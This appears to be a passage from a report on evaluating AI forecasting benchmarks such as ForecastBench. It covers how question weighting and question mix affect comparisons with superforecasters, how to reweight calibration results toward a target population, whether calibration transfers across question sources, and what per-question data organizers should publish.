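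Whether AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench can depend on how the questions are weighted. The benchmark gives its market and dataset halves equal weight, so each of the superforecasters' 57 market questions counts about nine times as much as each of their 521 dataset questions. In the institute's preliminary results, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, but only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry did on market questions. Most of the other systems now level with the superforecasters would move ahead if dataset questions counted for more and fall behind if market questions did.

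Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to both the questions and the two-year-old human forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series, and that few resemble the questions the company's clients ask. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update as a team.

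Another complaint is that models copy the market prices in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own test models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None, including the superforecasters, did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

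The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Until the results of that round are in, better evidence that the gap has become small comes from Metaculus's tournaments, where professionals and bots answer the same questions.

### What forecasting benchmarks ask about

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that a model can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident. Users therefore can't judge from an adjusted score whether to trust a model's 80% forecast. To apply a calibration result to real use, they need to know which questions were in the test.

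Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench's pool of available questions came from one database of armed conflicts. The mix in each round is different. Half of every round now consists of market questions, so the conflict database can supply at most half of the questions and half of the overall score. Kevin Murphy's more recent sample, from two rounds in the fall of 2025, contains all 200 market questions that had resolved by April 2026 and 40 questions from each of the five data sources. The table compares this sample with the questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025.

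| | ForecastBench sample | Metaculus tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 113 |
| Financial markets | 76 | 2 |
| Sports and entertainment | 69 | 2 |
| Geopolitics and conflict | 66 | 29 |
| Time until resolution | 7, 30 or 90 days (data); 1 week to 5 months (market) | mostly 1 to 8 weeks |
| Share resolving Yes | 12% (market half) | 22% |

Another 35 of the Metaculus questions concerned domestic politics, such as whether Samoa would be in a state of emergency on a given date.

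Many of the dataset questions are either nearly certain or nearly random. Half of the 40 conflict questions asked whether a type of violence would rise more than tenfold, and it never did. Half of the 40 Wikipedia questions asked whether anyone would develop a vaccine for some disease within three months, and nobody did. But stock prices are so hard to predict that BLF's index on those questions was 49.6, no better than always answering 50%. A model can be well calibrated on all of these by learning a few rules about the question templates.

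Market questions reflect what people like to bet on. In a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions are about sports. Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym that day. Many market questions are also nearly settled. Dominus found that half of those in ForecastBench had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

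The mix also changes over time, even within ForecastBench's market questions, whose sources stay the same. Kevin Murphy later ran BLF on 23,150 question-and-date pairs from 14 rounds. The market questions in the original two rounds were 6.5 index points easier than the rest, and the dataset questions were 1.2 points harder.

### Reweighting to a target population

If a report gives results for each type of question, readers can work out what they imply for a different mix. Overconfidence in the target population is

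$$\text{overconfidence}_{\text{target}}=\sum_g w_g\times\text{overconfidence}_g,$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is the share of type *g* in the target. Suppose a model's overconfidence is 0.02 on templated data questions and 0.12 on political ones.

| | Overconfidence | Share of the test | Share of a policy office's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated data questions | 0.02 | 90% | 30% |
| Political questions | 0.12 | 10% | 70% |
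| Weighted average | | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The benchmark reports a nearly calibrated model, but the policy office would find it three times as overconfident.

The same averaging works for the Brier score but not for ECE, because opposite errors can cancel when question types are mixed, as they did for the model tested on chemistry and history. A weighted average of the separate ECEs gives only an upper limit on the ECE of the mixed set. To calculate the exact figure, readers need the signed gap and the number of answers in each confidence bin for every type. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) extends the decomposition of the Brier score to forecasts with unequal weights.

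Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the test in the example had 900 data questions and 100 political ones, each political question would have to count 21 times as much as each data question to match the policy office's mix. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 200 here instead of 1,000. With a typical error of 0.4 on a single question, the estimate of 0.09 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.055.

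Reweighting the results can't correct for types of question that the test left out. Suppose a fifth of the office's questions are about what would happen under a proposed policy, and the test had none of these. If overconfidence on them could plausibly be between 0 and 0.3, overconfidence on the whole mix could be between 0.07 and 0.13. The honest options are to report that range or to add questions of the missing type to the test.

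Differences within a type are harder to notice. Suppose 80% of the political questions in the test looked one month ahead, with an overconfidence of 0.08, and 20% looked a year ahead, with 0.28. Their average is the 0.12 in the table. If the office's political questions have the opposite proportions, overconfidence is 0.24 on those questions and 0.17 on the office's whole mix, instead of 0.09. The calculation by topic doesn't show this difference because the label "political" covers both kinds of question.

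Narrower question types reduce this problem but leave fewer questions in each. The evaluator also has to define them using only information known before the outcome, or they will recreate the distortions of a failure filter. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), for example, sorts questions by difficulty based on how uncertain the average forecast is and how much the forecasters disagree, without using the resolution.

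### Does calibration carry over?

The available evidence suggests that calibration often fails to carry over between sources of questions. Kevin Murphy found that the same system tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on DBnomics questions, which ask about temperatures at French weather stations. Correcting both with one formula would make at least one of them worse. Kevin Murphy therefore tried the correction

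$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a\operatorname{logit}(p)+b+\delta_s,$$

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), *a* and *b* are the same for all questions, and δ<sub>s</sub> is a separate shift for each source. A new source has no estimated shift, so the correction offers little protection on questions unlike those already scored. For BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it brought no clear overall gain even on familiar sources.

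There is less direct evidence about time horizons. Merkle and colleagues found that all but one of their tournament's questions became easier as the resolution date approached. A model whose confidence responds too little to difficulty should therefore be more overconfident about distant events. ForecastBench includes dataset questions about outcomes up to ten years ahead, but only those for 7, 30 and 90 days ahead had resolved when Kevin Murphy scored the forecasts. Distance from the training data may matter too. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that accuracy often declines on events further beyond a model's training period, so an old model asked about next week may resemble a new one asked about next year.

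A model that copies a market price will be about as well calibrated as the market, but this doesn't show how well calibrated it would be on questions about a company's internal decisions, which have no market price to copy. The form of the question also matters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world, asks both yes-or-no questions and questions about quantities, such as the size of a treasury. Some models that ranked well on the yes-or-no questions ranked lower on the quantity questions. These rankings measure accuracy rather than calibration, but they make it risky to assume that a model that gives good yes-or-no probabilities will also give good ranges for quantities.

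Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, are common in practice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Evaluators can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, but this selection does not distort measured calibration, because the forecast applies only to those cases.

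Policymakers usually want to know whether the election result would cause the crash. Real events can't settle that, since only one result happens. To get around this, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing and observe how often the outcome changes. This again raises the question of whether calibration transfers, in this case from a game to politics.

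Even excellent general forecasters can be badly wrong in one field. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since 5% events do happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they aren't independent, because they all depend on the same underlying trend.

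### What to publish for reweighting

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* recommends reporting scores by type of question instead of a single total, and Paleka and colleagues ask for results by topic and time horizon. A file with one row per question is the most useful thing to publish. ForecastBench releases its forecasts and difficulty estimates, so Dominus could check the parity result without the institute's help.

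Each row should contain the question's wording, source and topic, any market price included in the prompt, the model's stated probability and the outcome. It should also give the date the question was written, the date the model answered it and the deadline, so that readers can separate short horizons from long ones and remove questions that resolved early. Questions that depend on the same event should share a label so that readers can account for the dependence when they calculate error bars.

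The report should also explain how the organizers chose the questions. If they drew 20 from each source regardless of its size, as Kevin Murphy did with the data sources, readers need each source's size to undo that choice. Organizers who adjust scores for difficulty should publish the unadjusted scores and the date of the adjustment next to the adjusted scores.

Some benchmarks have to keep their questions secret to stop models from training on them. They can still publish a table with a row for each type of question and confidence bin, giving the number of answers, their mean confidence and how many were right. A row might show that on political questions with a horizon of under three months, the model gave 40 answers with between 80% and 90% confidence, averaging 85%, and got 29 right. Readers can then calculate overconfidence and ECE for any mix of the question types in the table.
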